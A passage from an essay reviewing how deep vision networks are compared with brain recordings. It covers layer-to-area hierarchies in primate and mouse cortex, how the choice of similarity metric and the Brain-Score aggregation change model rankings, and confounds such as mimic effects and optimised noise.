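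Early layers might simply be harder to reconstruct, because a linear map from voxels cannot make a layer's responses vary in more directions than there are voxels, however many units the layer has. As a control, Sexton and Love replaced the brain data with 1,200 principal components of the image pixels, and the earliest layers did best. A limited number of dimensions therefore does not by itself favour late layers. However, the pixel data had no noise, whereas the fMRI data came from a single showing of each image.

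They also added random noise to the network's own responses and found that later layers removed much of it. This is only partly reassuring. Independent noise tends to cancel when later units pool over many inputs, but a fitted map would produce errors shared by many units, which may not cancel.

The first half of the brain hierarchy score also predicts the network from the brain, yet for AlexNet it shows a clear order. One reason may be that Nonaka and colleagues looked for the best area for each unit, while Sexton and Love looked for the best layer for each area. A made-up set of scores shows how much this can matter:

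| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| IT | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Choosing the best layer for each area (along the rows) matches both areas to the late layer, so there is no order. Choosing the best area for each layer (down the columns) matches the early layer to V1 and the late layer to IT, so the order is perfect. The first method will hide a real difference between areas if late layers are easier to predict from any brain data. The second may choose the same area for every layer if that area has cleaner recordings than the others.

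### Predicting V1 to V4 without a hierarchy

Even if a network's layers match the visual areas in order, the network might not need that order to predict brain responses. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on fMRI responses from eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. One network had a single chain of layers that predicted V1, V2, V3 and V4 together. Another had four separate branches, one per area, each trained independently. In both networks, the prediction for each voxel could use any layer.

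The two networks predicted brain activity about equally well, with a modest advantage for the branched one in V4. In the single-chain network, the lower half of the layers contributed about 60% of the prediction for V1 and 30% for V4. In the branched network, the lower half contributed about 75% for V1 through V3 and over 90% for V4, so predicting V4 required no more depth than predicting V1.

Both networks did learn receptive fields that grow from V1 to V4. St-Yves and colleagues argue that a single chain of layers ties this growth to depth, because only later layers have units that cover more of the image. A V4 voxel may therefore match a late layer because its receptive field is large, even if its features would take no more steps to compute than those of earlier areas.

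The branched network is clearly wrong as anatomy, since removing its V1 branch would leave the other three unaffected, whereas removing V1 from a brain silences much of V2 to V4. The experiment is informative because prediction scores did not distinguish this wrong wiring from a more plausible one. The result covers only V1 to V4, so IT may still require more depth. The networks also explained at most 78% of the explainable variance in an area, and a hierarchy might matter for the remaining variance.

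### Newer vision models

Recent work uses large transformers instead of small convolutional networks. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn from photographs without labels. The largest has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion images. The researchers used ridge regression to predict the fMRI responses of eight people and the MEG responses of four.

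Areas further from V1 tended to match later layers, with a correlation of 0.38 between distance and best layer. The researchers measured distance as a straight line in millimetres, which they call a coarse stand-in for an area's place in the hierarchy. A layer's depth correlated much more strongly with the time at which it best predicted the MEG signal, at 0.96 according to the paper's text and 0.84 according to a figure caption.

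The order in time also appeared early in training. It reached half its final strength after 0.7% of training, compared with 2% for the prediction score and 4% for the order across areas. A network can therefore acquire much of the brain's order in time well before its features reach their final accuracy in predicting the brain.

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) also found the usual order across areas in DINOv3. It then repeated the comparison with the network's gradients, the training signals that run from the last layer back to the first. The order reversed, and early visual areas best matched the gradients of deep layers.

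With RSA, the depth of the layers that best matched an early visual area depended strongly on the type of network. In *One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos*, Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues (2025) compared 99 networks with fMRI from ten people who watched 102 three-second videos. Among networks trained to recognise actions in video, V2 best matched layers about 10% of the way through the transformers but about 60% of the way through the convolutional networks. The two types still had similar highest scores in most areas. Brain-Score keeps only the best layer for each area (*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, 2026), so this difference in depth would not affect a network's place on the leaderboard.

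Sartzetaki and colleagues suggest that V2 matched such late convolutional layers because the stimuli were moving, but the metric is at least as likely a cause. Storrs and colleagues had earlier used still images and RSA without fitting, and placed V1 at 59% of network depth, almost the same as V2 here. Reweighting the components moved V1's match to an earlier layer.

### Six areas of the mouse cortex

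Mouse areas are harder to order because they differ less from one another. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, introduced the term pseudo-depth to describe where each area falls in a network. They used Allen Brain Observatory calcium-imaging data from nearly 60,000 neurons in 243 mice, covering VISp and five higher areas, VISl (also called LM), VISal, VISpm, VISam and VISrl. The mice saw 118 natural images for a quarter of a second each. Shi and colleagues pooled neurons from different mice into one response matrix per area, with a row for each image and a column for each of typically thousands of neurons.

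They used VGG16, the same design Sexton and Love used, trained to classify photographs, as their reference for comparison. They shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels to approximate a mouse's poor eyesight.

The study used two metrics. One was a similarity-matrix metric, a form of RSA with a rank correlation. The other was SVCCA, with each system reduced to its 40 largest principal components.

Without that reduction, CCA would have rated every layer an equally good match for every area, because there were thousands of neurons and only 118 images. This follows from the theorem on invertible linear maps.

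Keeping 40 components breaks the tie, but two unrelated sets of 40 components, measured on 118 images, still have an average canonical correlation of about 0.52. Shi and colleagues therefore shuffled the images to show the baseline score without any real match. They describe SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear transformations, which is not strictly true of any truncated version.

Before turning to the mice, they tested both metrics on VGG16 itself. They sampled units from one layer, treated them as recorded neurons and compared them with every layer. Small samples greatly lowered the scores, which approached their full values at around 2,000 units. About 1,000 units were enough to identify the layer they came from. Real recordings probably need at least this many neurons, because the network's units have no noise.

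For the six mouse areas, the two metrics agreed on some points but not on others:

| Result | Similarity-matrix metric | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Best match is in the middle layers | Yes | Yes |
| Clear order among the higher areas | No | No |
| VISam and VISrl have the lowest scores | Yes | Yes |
| VISp comes before the other areas | The paper contradicts itself | Yes |
| Image resolution affects pseudo-depth | Little | Yes, within the middle layers |

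The contradiction about VISp matters because the paper's abstract presents VISp's earlier position as a main finding. The section on whole areas lists this finding among the results common to both metrics, but the later section on image resolution states that VISp had an earlier pseudo-depth under SVCCA and not under the similarity-matrix metric. It is safer to conclude that only SVCCA supports the finding. Electrode recordings by Siegle and colleagues also put VISp at the bottom of the cortical hierarchy, but that evidence comes from response times and receptive fields, not from a match with network layers.

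The similarity-matrix metric was also less precise for VISl and VISpm, where its scores varied more from one sample of neurons to the next and left a wider range of possible pseudo-depths. When Shi and colleagues split the areas by cortical layer and cell type, SVCCA showed the same trends as before. Under the similarity-matrix metric, some subgroups in VISl and VISpm matched VGG16 better than their whole area did. Many subgroups had fewer than 2,000 neurons, so the researchers drew 2,000 with replacement. Repeated neurons add no information, so these scores are less certain than scores from 2,000 distinct neurons would be.

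Shi and colleagues conclude that the higher areas work largely in parallel. The results from both metrics are consistent with this, but neither metric can rule out a shallow hierarchy. In the tests on VGG16, the similarity-matrix metric stopped getting better at separating neighbouring layers at about 120 images, while SVCCA kept improving with more images. A hierarchy too shallow to detect with 118 images might therefore show up under SVCCA with a larger set.

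The researchers suggest that VISam and VISrl scored low because these areas do a different kind of processing from the one VGG16 learned. Less reliable responses in these areas would also lower the scores, because the scores were not measured relative to a noise ceiling.

The match with middle layers is the most robust result. It held when the metric or the image size changed. With the similarity-matrix metric, it also held for AlexNet, a ResNet and two other copies of VGG16. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that even VISp represents more than simple edges.

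### Image size and receptive fields

An area's pseudo-depth can change with the resolution of the input image, even if the brain and the network stay the same. In VGG16, a unit covers 16 × 16 pixels of the image at layer 6 and 32 × 32 at layer 8, counting pooling steps as layers, as Shi and colleagues do. A neuron that responds to a quarter of the image's width covers 16 pixels of a 64-pixel image, which matches layer 6. If the same image is enlarged to 128 pixels, the neuron covers 32 pixels, which matches layer 8. If it is shrunk to 32 pixels, the neuron covers 8, which falls between layers 3 and 4. If receptive-field size alone determined the match, each doubling of the resolution would move the neuron two or three layers deeper.

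Shi and colleagues repeated their comparison at these three sizes. The pseudo-depths from SVCCA shifted with resolution, while those from the similarity-matrix metric barely changed. This may be another reason VISp came earlier under SVCCA. Its receptive fields are smaller than those of the other areas, so it could match earlier layers even if its features were just as complex. VGG16 was also trained on larger images, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether a network trained at 64 pixels would give the same results.

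One partial remedy is to measure each voxel's receptive field separately and build it into the model. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* does this with AlexNet, weighting each layer's responses by the part of the image that the voxel covers. This controls for the location of the receptive field, but units in deeper layers still cover more of the image than units in earlier ones. The same confound exists in the mouse brain, where receptive fields grow with an area's anatomical rank. Because depth and receptive-field size also grow together in an ordinary network, we cannot tell from its layers whether a later pseudo-depth reflects more processing or only larger receptive fields.

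## How the ranking of brain models changes with the metric

Conclusions about which architectures and training methods make a network brain-like can change with the metric used to rank the networks.

Ansh Soni, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues made this argument in a 2024 preprint, *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, which they revised and retitled in July 2026. They scored a collection of networks against brain data using ridge regression, RSA and CKA. *Contravariance Theory* quotes the correlations between the three sets of scores from the 2024 version. The last two columns of the table below follow from those correlations if the scores have a bell-shaped distribution.

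| Metrics | Correlation across networks | Shared variance | Pairs of networks in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression and RSA | 0.73 | 53% | 24% |
| Ridge regression and CKA | 0.67 | 45% | 27% |
| RSA and CKA | 0.64 | 41% | 28% |

### What the correlations mean for a ranking

Two unrelated metrics would rank half of all pairs of networks in opposite orders, so the rankings from these three metrics are fairly similar. The order of two networks that are far apart in the ranking would rarely change with the metric.

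The top rank is much less stable across metrics. With 50 networks and a correlation of 0.73, the network ranked first under ridge regression would also rank first under RSA only a little over a quarter of the time, and on average it would rank about fifth. The correlation is also lower among high-scoring networks, because comparing only these networks leaves out the large differences between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. The correlation with RSA drops from 0.73 to 0.54 among the top half of networks by ridge regression, and to 0.40 among the top tenth.

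Two metrics can also correlate highly across networks and still rank groups of networks differently. Suppose two untrained networks score 0.10 and 0.20 under both regression and RSA. Two convolutional networks score 0.50 and 0.52 under regression, and 0.45 and 0.47 under RSA. Two transformers score 0.55 and 0.57 under regression, but 0.40 and 0.42 under RSA. Across the six networks, the two metrics correlate at 0.97. Yet both transformers score higher than both convolutional networks under regression and lower under RSA, so a study comparing the two architectures would reach opposite conclusions depending on the metric.

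RSA and CKA have the lowest correlation of the three pairs, though not by much. This is odd because the two metrics can be the same calculation under some settings. But RSA studies often use correlation distance and skip the centring, and these settings may matter as much as the choice between regression-based and geometry-based metrics.

*Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* compares AlexNet with a much newer vision transformer from CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. The transformer's RSA scores against human fMRI were generally lower than AlexNet's with correlation distance, but slightly higher with Euclidean distance.

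Sometimes the same models rank first under different metrics. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 image and video models with the fMRI responses of ten people to three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models that learn without labels by filling in hidden parts of a video, had the highest overall score under both ridge regression and RSA.

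### How averaging picks the winner

Brain-Score's overall ranking also depends on how it combines its many scores. The neural score is an average over V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural score measures how closely a network's image classifications match those of people or monkeys, including their mistakes. The overall score is the mean of the neural and behavioural scores.

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, checked whether these scores agree. Across 80 networks with complete results, the average correlation between metrics was only 0.198, and some correlations between neural and behavioural scores were negative. Behavioural metrics agreed well with one another, especially those that used the same dataset. V4 metrics also agreed better with one another than with other metrics, as did IT metrics.

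The researchers added two measures from outside Brain-Score. One tests how well a network predicts which of three pictures people will pick as the odd one out. It correlated more strongly with V1 scores than with IT scores or other behavioural scores, which is surprising because the task involves judging whole objects. The other compares the image regions a network relies on with those people attend to, and it did not correlate significantly with any other score. Only 42 networks had scores on all of these measures, and most of the correlations were not significant, so the link with V1 may not appear in a larger set.

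The low average correlation is only partly due to the choice of similarity metric, because Brain-Score's metrics also differ in brain area, images and species, and some measure behaviour while others measure neurons. For example, a network could predict V1 well and IT badly whichever similarity metric is used.

When behavioural and neural scores rank networks differently, the overall ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. On Brain-Score, behavioural scores explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores explained 33.33%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two kinds of score are correlated. If these shares are squared correlations, the behavioural scores varied almost four times as much as the neural ones. A plain average depends more on whichever score varies more. The top two networks on the leaderboard at the time ranked 71st and 75th on neural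 scores.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the metrics into a ranking. The first rescales every metric to the same mean and standard deviation before averaging, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original. A few extreme neural scores limited the effect of rescaling by inflating the standard deviation, which shrank the differences among the other networks. The second averages each network's ranks across all metrics, and its ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

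A rank correlation of 0.47 means that about a third of all pairs of networks switched order, even though the underlying scores stayed the same. That is a larger share than Soni and colleagues' correlations imply for a switch from regression to RSA. The researchers nevertheless describe the changes in order as arguably not dramatic.

Neither rescaling the scores nor using ranks is clearly better than taking the plain average. Rescaled scores change whenever someone adds a new network to the leaderboard, and ranks don't show how large the differences between networks are. Missing scores are a problem under any method, and only 88 of the 241 networks had a score on every metric that counts towards the total.

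### Comparing decisions image by image

Regression and RSA are sensitive to any feature that varies across images, whether or not it helps to recognise objects. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, restrict the comparison to what matters for telling categories apart. Their method works as follows:

1. Take two categories, such as cars and planes, and reduce each system's responses to 25 principal components.
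2. In each system, find the direction that best separates the two categories, using a standard method called linear discriminant analysis.
3. Project every image onto that direction. The result is the image's decision variable, which measures how strongly the system's responses favour one category over the other.
4. Correlate the two systems' decision variables across the images of one category.
5. Repeat this for each category in every pair of categories, and average the correlations.

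Correlating two systems' decision variables within a category is a much harder test than comparing their accuracy. Suppose three pictures of cars have decision variables of 3, 2 and 1 in one system and 1, 2 and 3 in the other, and all planes have negative values. Both systems classify every picture correctly, but their decision variables for the cars have a correlation of −1, because the clearest car for one system is the most doubtful for the other.

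To correct for noise, the researchers split each system's neurons or units into two halves and compute decision variables from each half. They then divide the geometric mean of the correlations between systems by the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of the same system. If a monkey's two halves correlate at 0.6, a network's two halves correlate at 0.95, and the monkey's halves correlate with the network's at 0.3, the corrected score is 0.3/√(0.6 × 0.95), or 0.40.

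Linear discriminant analysis can undo invertible linear transformations, but keeping only 25 components makes the result depend on the components' size, as in SVCCA. Qian and colleagues report that their results are robust to the details of this step.

The recordings came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories, with 100 neurons per monkey from V4 and IT combined. The monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower decision variable correlations with the monkeys (correlation of −0.70).

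Two popular ways of improving networks did not help. Nine networks with adversarial training averaged 0.27. They correlated with one another at 0.69, so they had converged on a similar solution, but it differed from the monkeys'. Thirteen networks, including CLIP, that were trained on larger or more varied data averaged 0.24.

The decline with accuracy is steady but small. The networks' scores varied by about 0.05 around their average, so a network one standard deviation more accurate than another scored about 0.035 lower. The gap between networks and monkeys is many times larger. The 43 networks come from a smaller number of families whose members have similar decision variables, so they are not independent evidence. Newer families tend to be more accurate, so the decline could reflect their architecture or training recipe rather than accuracy itself.

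The brain data are also limited. The benchmark of 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys, and it varied by area, from 0.63 in V4 to 0.41 in IT.

### Accuracy, scale and similarity to the brain

The decline contrasts with the early finding by Yamins and colleagues that, under linear regression, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. *Contravariance Theory* still describes this as the general pattern under linear mapping, for sounds and language as well as images, and cites a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues as a recent example from vision. According to Höfling and colleagues, that study found high linear predictivity across cortical areas in models trained to predict how a scene will change.

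However, *Brain-Score*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, already reported that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the brain weakened at about 70% accuracy, and that some smaller networks were more brain-like than many of the most accurate ones. A 2023 study by Drew Linsley and colleagues, which Ahlert and colleagues cite, found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match IT worse.

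Studies using other metrics also give little support to the idea that bigger and better networks are more brain-like. Qian and colleagues cite two examples. Sartzetaki and colleagues compared 99 networks using RSA and found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. Conwell, Prince and colleagues used a variant of RSA and found no significant benefit from training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet.

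Nonaka and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to predict individual brain regions better but have lower brain hierarchy scores. Both trends came from the same networks and recordings, so the disagreement can't be due to differences in networks or data, as it might be when comparing separate studies.

Brain similarity rises with ImageNet accuracy under regression but falls under decision variable correlation. One reason these results may be compatible is that they partly concern different networks. The early studies included many weak models, while most ready-made ImageNet networks are now in the accuracy range where Brain-Score's trend had already weakened. Within that range, similarity is flat under regression and falls under decision variable correlation, so the two results conflict less.

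The choice of layer differs too. Brain-Score uses whichever layer best matches each area, whereas Qian and colleagues always used the next-to-last layer. In a highly accurate network, that layer may specialise in ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while an earlier layer still resembles IT. Repeating the analysis with each network's best layer would show how much of the decline is due to the choice of layer.

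The two methods also reward different features. Encoding an object's position and size can help a network predict more of IT's responses, but it doesn't help the network match the monkeys' decision variables. More accurate networks could therefore carry more of the information in IT and still separate cars from planes along a different direction.

Behavioural comparisons have a further complication. Earlier studies measured how often networks and people make mistakes on the same images, using Cohen's kappa, a score of agreement beyond chance. They found that training on more data made networks more human-like. Qian and colleagues show that kappa is sensitive to accuracy itself. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed

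(1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

A network that is 30 percentage points less accurate than people on distorted images can score at most 0.45, however similar its decisions are otherwise. If the gap is 10 points, the limit is 0.80. So a network can become more "human-like" by this measure just by closing the accuracy gap.

Comparisons of ready-made networks cannot separate the effects of size, data and training method, because all three change together from one generation of networks to the next. Raugel and colleagues avoided this problem by training a family of DINOv3 models that varied these factors systematically. Their design is better for studying scale, but they computed their prediction scores with ridge regression, so the scores cannot show whether decision variable correlation would rise or fall with scale.

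### Why the rankings differ

One explanation is that each metric measures a different but real aspect of similarity. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) calls representational similarity inherently multidimensional, and Ahlert and colleagues reach a similar view, assuming that all the metrics are sound. This is partly true mathematically. A network that has the brain's features in the wrong proportions should score well under regression and poorly under RSA, and both scores would be correct.

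Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, show how a correct score can mislead. They analysed simple two-layer networks whose learning they could describe exactly. Networks that learned to compute the same function from the same task had similar or different geometries depending on the size of their random starting weights. Very wide networks trained on two different tasks looked dissimilar if they started with small weights and similar if they started with large ones. With large starting weights, training barely changes the first layer, so the geometry reflects the input more than the task.

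The scores in this example describe the geometry accurately, but it is a mistake to infer the task from that geometry. A researcher trying to identify which task had shaped a brain area could pick the wrong one because of a setting unrelated to the task. Grant and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the method according to the hypothesis they are testing.

Rankings may also disagree because some metrics measure similarity poorly. Murphy and colleagues showed that standard CKA does so when units outnumber stimuli. A ranking based on standard CKA may partly reflect the width of the networks' layers, in which case its disagreement with a regression-based ranking would not be evidence about the brain.

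The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that the field adopted regression predictivity as a proxy for a good model without defining what a good model is. It describes a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit.

Researchers can test a metric by using a known network in place of the brain. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) summarises such a test by Han and colleagues. When the known network was among the candidates, CKA ranked it highest, while regression identified most networks but not all. When it was missing, CKA did not distinguish well between convolutional networks and transformers, and regression was somewhat less likely to pick the wrong family. The second situation is closer to neuroscience, since no candidate is an exact copy of the brain.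 But the test used noiseless responses, so it does not show how well either metric performs on real recordings.

Many differences in rank may also be too small to mean anything. Höfling and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the best model's score by repeatedly resampling their ten participants. They called another model "effectively equivalent" if its average score fell within the resulting 95% interval. Several models met this criterion for most brain regions, even though they differed in architecture, training task and data. Under regression, the best models also matched or exceeded the score obtained by comparing one person's brain with another's. If several models are effectively tied, switching metrics can change which one ranks first even when the two metrics don't conflict.

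This rule probably overstates the number of ties. Noisy data from one person lowers every model's score, which widens the interval without making the models harder to tell apart. Comparing the models within each person would detect a consistent difference, such as one model beating another by 0.01 in all ten people, even if scores range from 0.1 to 0.3 across people. However, the rule also ignores uncertainty from the choice of videos, which could make real ties look like differences.

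Noise can also lower the correlation between two metrics that rank networks in much the same way. If each metric's scores would correlate at 0.8 with scores from a repeat measurement on new data, and the two metrics' errors are independent, then even metrics that agreed perfectly apart from noise would correlate at only 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.73 would then mean a true correlation of 0.91. But two metrics computed from the same recordings share some errors, which raises the observed correlation.

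To help separate these explanations, researchers could split the data and rank the networks twice with each metric, using different images and animals each time. If the two rankings from one metric differ as much as rankings from different metrics do, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If each metric reproduces its own ranking but not the other's, either the metrics measure different things or at least one has a systematic bias, and tests with known networks can help to tell which. *Contravariance Theory* adds that redundant units or uneven sampling of neurons could also cause the gaps between metrics.

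### Reporting several metrics

Williams argues in The Transmitter that a single number cannot capture how similar a model is to a brain, and that neuroscientists should report several. He objects to ranking models on one leaderboard because doing so puts scores ahead of scientific understanding. He draws a comparison with kidney research in the 1960s, when scientists found that species with a thicker inner kidney layer produce more concentrated urine. The correlation mattered because it helped confirm how the kidney concentrates urine, not because thickness was of interest as a score.

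Using several metrics helps only if they differ in relevant ways. Agreement between centred RSA and linear CKA, for example, may tell us nothing new. It is more informative to combine regression, which tests for shared information, with a metric that compares geometry. Decision variable correlation can also show whether the model and the brain separate categories in similar ways.

Disagreements between metrics can show how a network differs from the brain. High regression scores with low RSA scores suggest that the network has many of the brain's features but in different proportions. Researchers can test this by reweighting the features, as Storrs and colleagues did. High regression scores with low decision variable correlation suggest that the network predicts much of the neural response but relies on different features from the brain to tell categories apart.

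V-JEPA 2 led under both regression and RSA, so its lead is probably not due to the choice between those two metrics. But both scores came from the same ten people and the same videos, so any peculiarities of that dataset could affect both.

Reporting several metrics can also tempt researchers to select the ones that favour a particular network. With more than 30 available, each with its own settings, they can probably find one that favours almost any network. Choosing the metrics before seeing the scores would prevent this. Averaging the metrics into one number would leave the problem in place, because researchers would still have to choose the weights, and on Brain-Score that choice was enough to reorder the networks.

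## High scores between systems that work differently

A network that scores well under regression, RSA and CKA may still process images differently from the brain. Cichy and colleagues took the match between distance tables as evidence that the need to categorise objects shapes the brain's visual hierarchy. Other researchers have tested this kind of inference from similarity scores by comparing systems whose workings they already know.

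### When one pixel is enough

RSA compares the distances between images without regard to which image features produce them. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) point out that a system that responds only to shape could therefore match one that responds only to glossiness, if objects with similar shapes also have similar gloss. They call such a match a mimic effect.

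Their simplest example describes each object by two numbers. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between objects, and the other's depend only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the objects cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are 9.9 apart in distance and 76 degrees apart in angle, so both systems separate them and the two geometries correlate highly. If the same two systems are given objects clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the distance is still 9.9 but the angle is zero, and the correlation is low.

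The researchers then trained one copy of the network VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and other copies on photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. For some of these copies, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. All the pixel-trained copies classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance without it, so they relied on it entirely. Yet when the test images contained the pixel, the copies with matched positions had about as high an RSA score with the ordinary network as two ordinary networks had with each other. Copies whose pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's geometry scored much lower.

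The same trick worked with recordings from monkey IT, made while the monkeys viewed the 3,200 object images that Brain-Score uses. The networks saw those images with a small white patch added. A network that relied only on the patch matched IT as well as a network trained on ImageNet, provided that the patch positions followed IT's geometry. The comparison is somewhat artificial because the monkeys had seen the images without the patches. The main analysis also used only the 28 distances between the eight object categories, although the full table of distances between images gave qualitatively similar results.

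Real confounds might rarely line up so neatly with a brain's geometry, so in their last experiment the researchers placed the pixels without using any brain data. They took 92 images from earlier comparisons of networks with human IT and followed the natural grouping of the categories. Pixels for animate things were near one another, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched human IT as well as a network trained on ordinary images. Random positions gave significantly lower scores. Colour or texture could have the same effect as the pixel if it follows the same grouping, as it probably does in many image sets.

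Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether such confounds explain any published score. A later version of their work, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the confounds probably exist in datasets used in current and past research.

They also discuss the philosophical reply that a representation is simply a pattern of similarities. On this view, the pixel network shares something with IT, because both separate animate things from inanimate ones. The only mistake would be to infer that they use the same visual features to do so. I think this reply is reasonable, but it makes any claim of similarity depend on the set of images used, since the match disappeared once the pixel was gone.

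### Swapping the backgrounds

One way to look for a confound is to change the suspected feature and see whether the score stays high. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) did this for regression in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, using the same IT recordings. Brain-Score uses these recordings, made with pictures of objects on random backgrounds, as a test of object recognition.

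The researchers set aside 168 pairs of pictures that showed the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds, and fitted the regression on the remaining pictures with Brain-Score's code. In the control condition, the network processed the same picture the monkey saw. In the swap condition, it processed the other picture in the pair. The swap more than halved the explained variance for the four networks tested. The remaining explained variance may not reflect object recognition either, because the two pictures in a pair also share the object's texture.

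The result undermines the use of this score as a measure of object recognition, but it does not show that the networks differ from IT. IT neurons may also respond to backgrounds, in which case even a perfect copy of a monkey's IT would predict less well when shown the wrong background. Running the same swap with a second monkey's IT as the predictor would show how large a drop to expect from a system that works like IT.

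### Which categories to compare

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026) argues more broadly that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of metric. Its main evidence comes from speech. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give vowels a known arrangement, so the researchers could check how well the distances between vowels in each representation matched the true distances. They tested 27 representations in 15 languages.

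In English, pre-trained speech models scored 0.0545 higher than simple descriptions of the sound spectrum. But if two analysts each picked five vowel categories at random, the gaps they found would differ by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005. The choice of metric also mattered less than which categories were picked. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, although these fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 without the untrained and other control systems.

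The representations' rankings were more stable than the gaps between their scores. Rankings from two random sets of 14 categories were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.93. With only five categories, the correlation among the trained and spectral representations was 0.31.

This evidence bears on the visual cortex only indirectly. The study used no brain recordings, and its one test on images was about the choice of layer, not the choice of categories. That test used dSprites, a set of artificial images generated from known factors. When the researchers compared three trained vision networks at the same relative depth, rather than at each one's best layer, raw pixels matched the known factors better than any of the networks did.

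The vowel result is also most relevant to studies that average over categories. Five categories give only ten distances, whereas 3,200 images give over five million. A comparison based on eight object categories, like the main IT analysis by Dujmović and colleagues, is much closer to the five-category case. The pixel experiments are better evidence that the choice of stimuli can change the answer in comparisons between single images.

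### Noise optimised to match a brain

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the responses rather than the images. They began with a table of random numbers the same size as a set of monkey recordings and adjusted the numbers step by step to raise the similarity score, stopping when it was close to 1. As the score rose, they tested whether a simple decoder could read the experiment's variables as accurately from the synthetic data as from the neurons. For the object images, the variable was which of eight categories the monkey had seen.

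They did this for five datasets, including the object and texture recordings behind Brain-Score, and found no single threshold for a good score. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which the synthetic data contained most of the decodable information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the metric. This score also varied by dataset. On a version of Procrustes rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal recordings but over 0.8 for recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements.

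The clearest failure came from recordings in the frontal eye field of monkeys that watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. CKA and linear regression without held-out data could both score close to 1 when the monkey's current task could be decoded less well from the synthetic data than from the neurons. Ridge regression failed in the same way at some penalties, even when tested on held-out conditions.

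CKA's emphasis on large components helps to explain this. Suppose we replace one principal component of a recording with noise of the same variance. If λₖ is that component's variance, Cloos and colleagues show that the scores between the original and altered recordings are approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

cosine of the Procrustes angle ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

If five components hold 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the variance, destroying the third lowers CKA only to 0.98 but the Procrustes cosine to 0.90. If that component alone distinguished the two tasks, a system could have a CKA score of 0.98 and no information about the task. Optimising pairs of metrics together on the frontal eye field data also showed that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

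These experiments show that systems that work differently can still score highly, but not how often this happens in practice. Optimised noise is a worst case because the optimisation procedure had direct access to the recordings and the metric. A network trained on photographs had access to neither, so its high score is harder to dismiss. Cloos and colleagues note that some of the behaviour they observed may come from their optimisation method rather than the metrics.

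### Recovering a known network

If a high score identifies a mechanism, the right network should score highest when another network stands in for the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran this test in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, using the known networks mentioned in the previous section, because scores on real recordings had become so similar. Across 15 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, regression scores had a standard deviation of only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Either these designs are about equally good models of the brain, or the method cannot distinguish them.

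Han and colleagues compared six candidate networks, each with a different design, to a target network. The target had the same design as one of the candidates but, in nearly all cases, had started training from different random weights. They used the 3,200 object images from Brain-Score and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, far more than the few hundred neurons in a typical recording.

CKA sometimes chose correctly by only a small margin, and regression sometimes made mistakes. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, regression favoured CORnet-S, which has them, so a researcher who did not know the target was ResNet18 would have concluded that it was recurrent. This matters because, as Han and colleagues note, an earlier study argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better.

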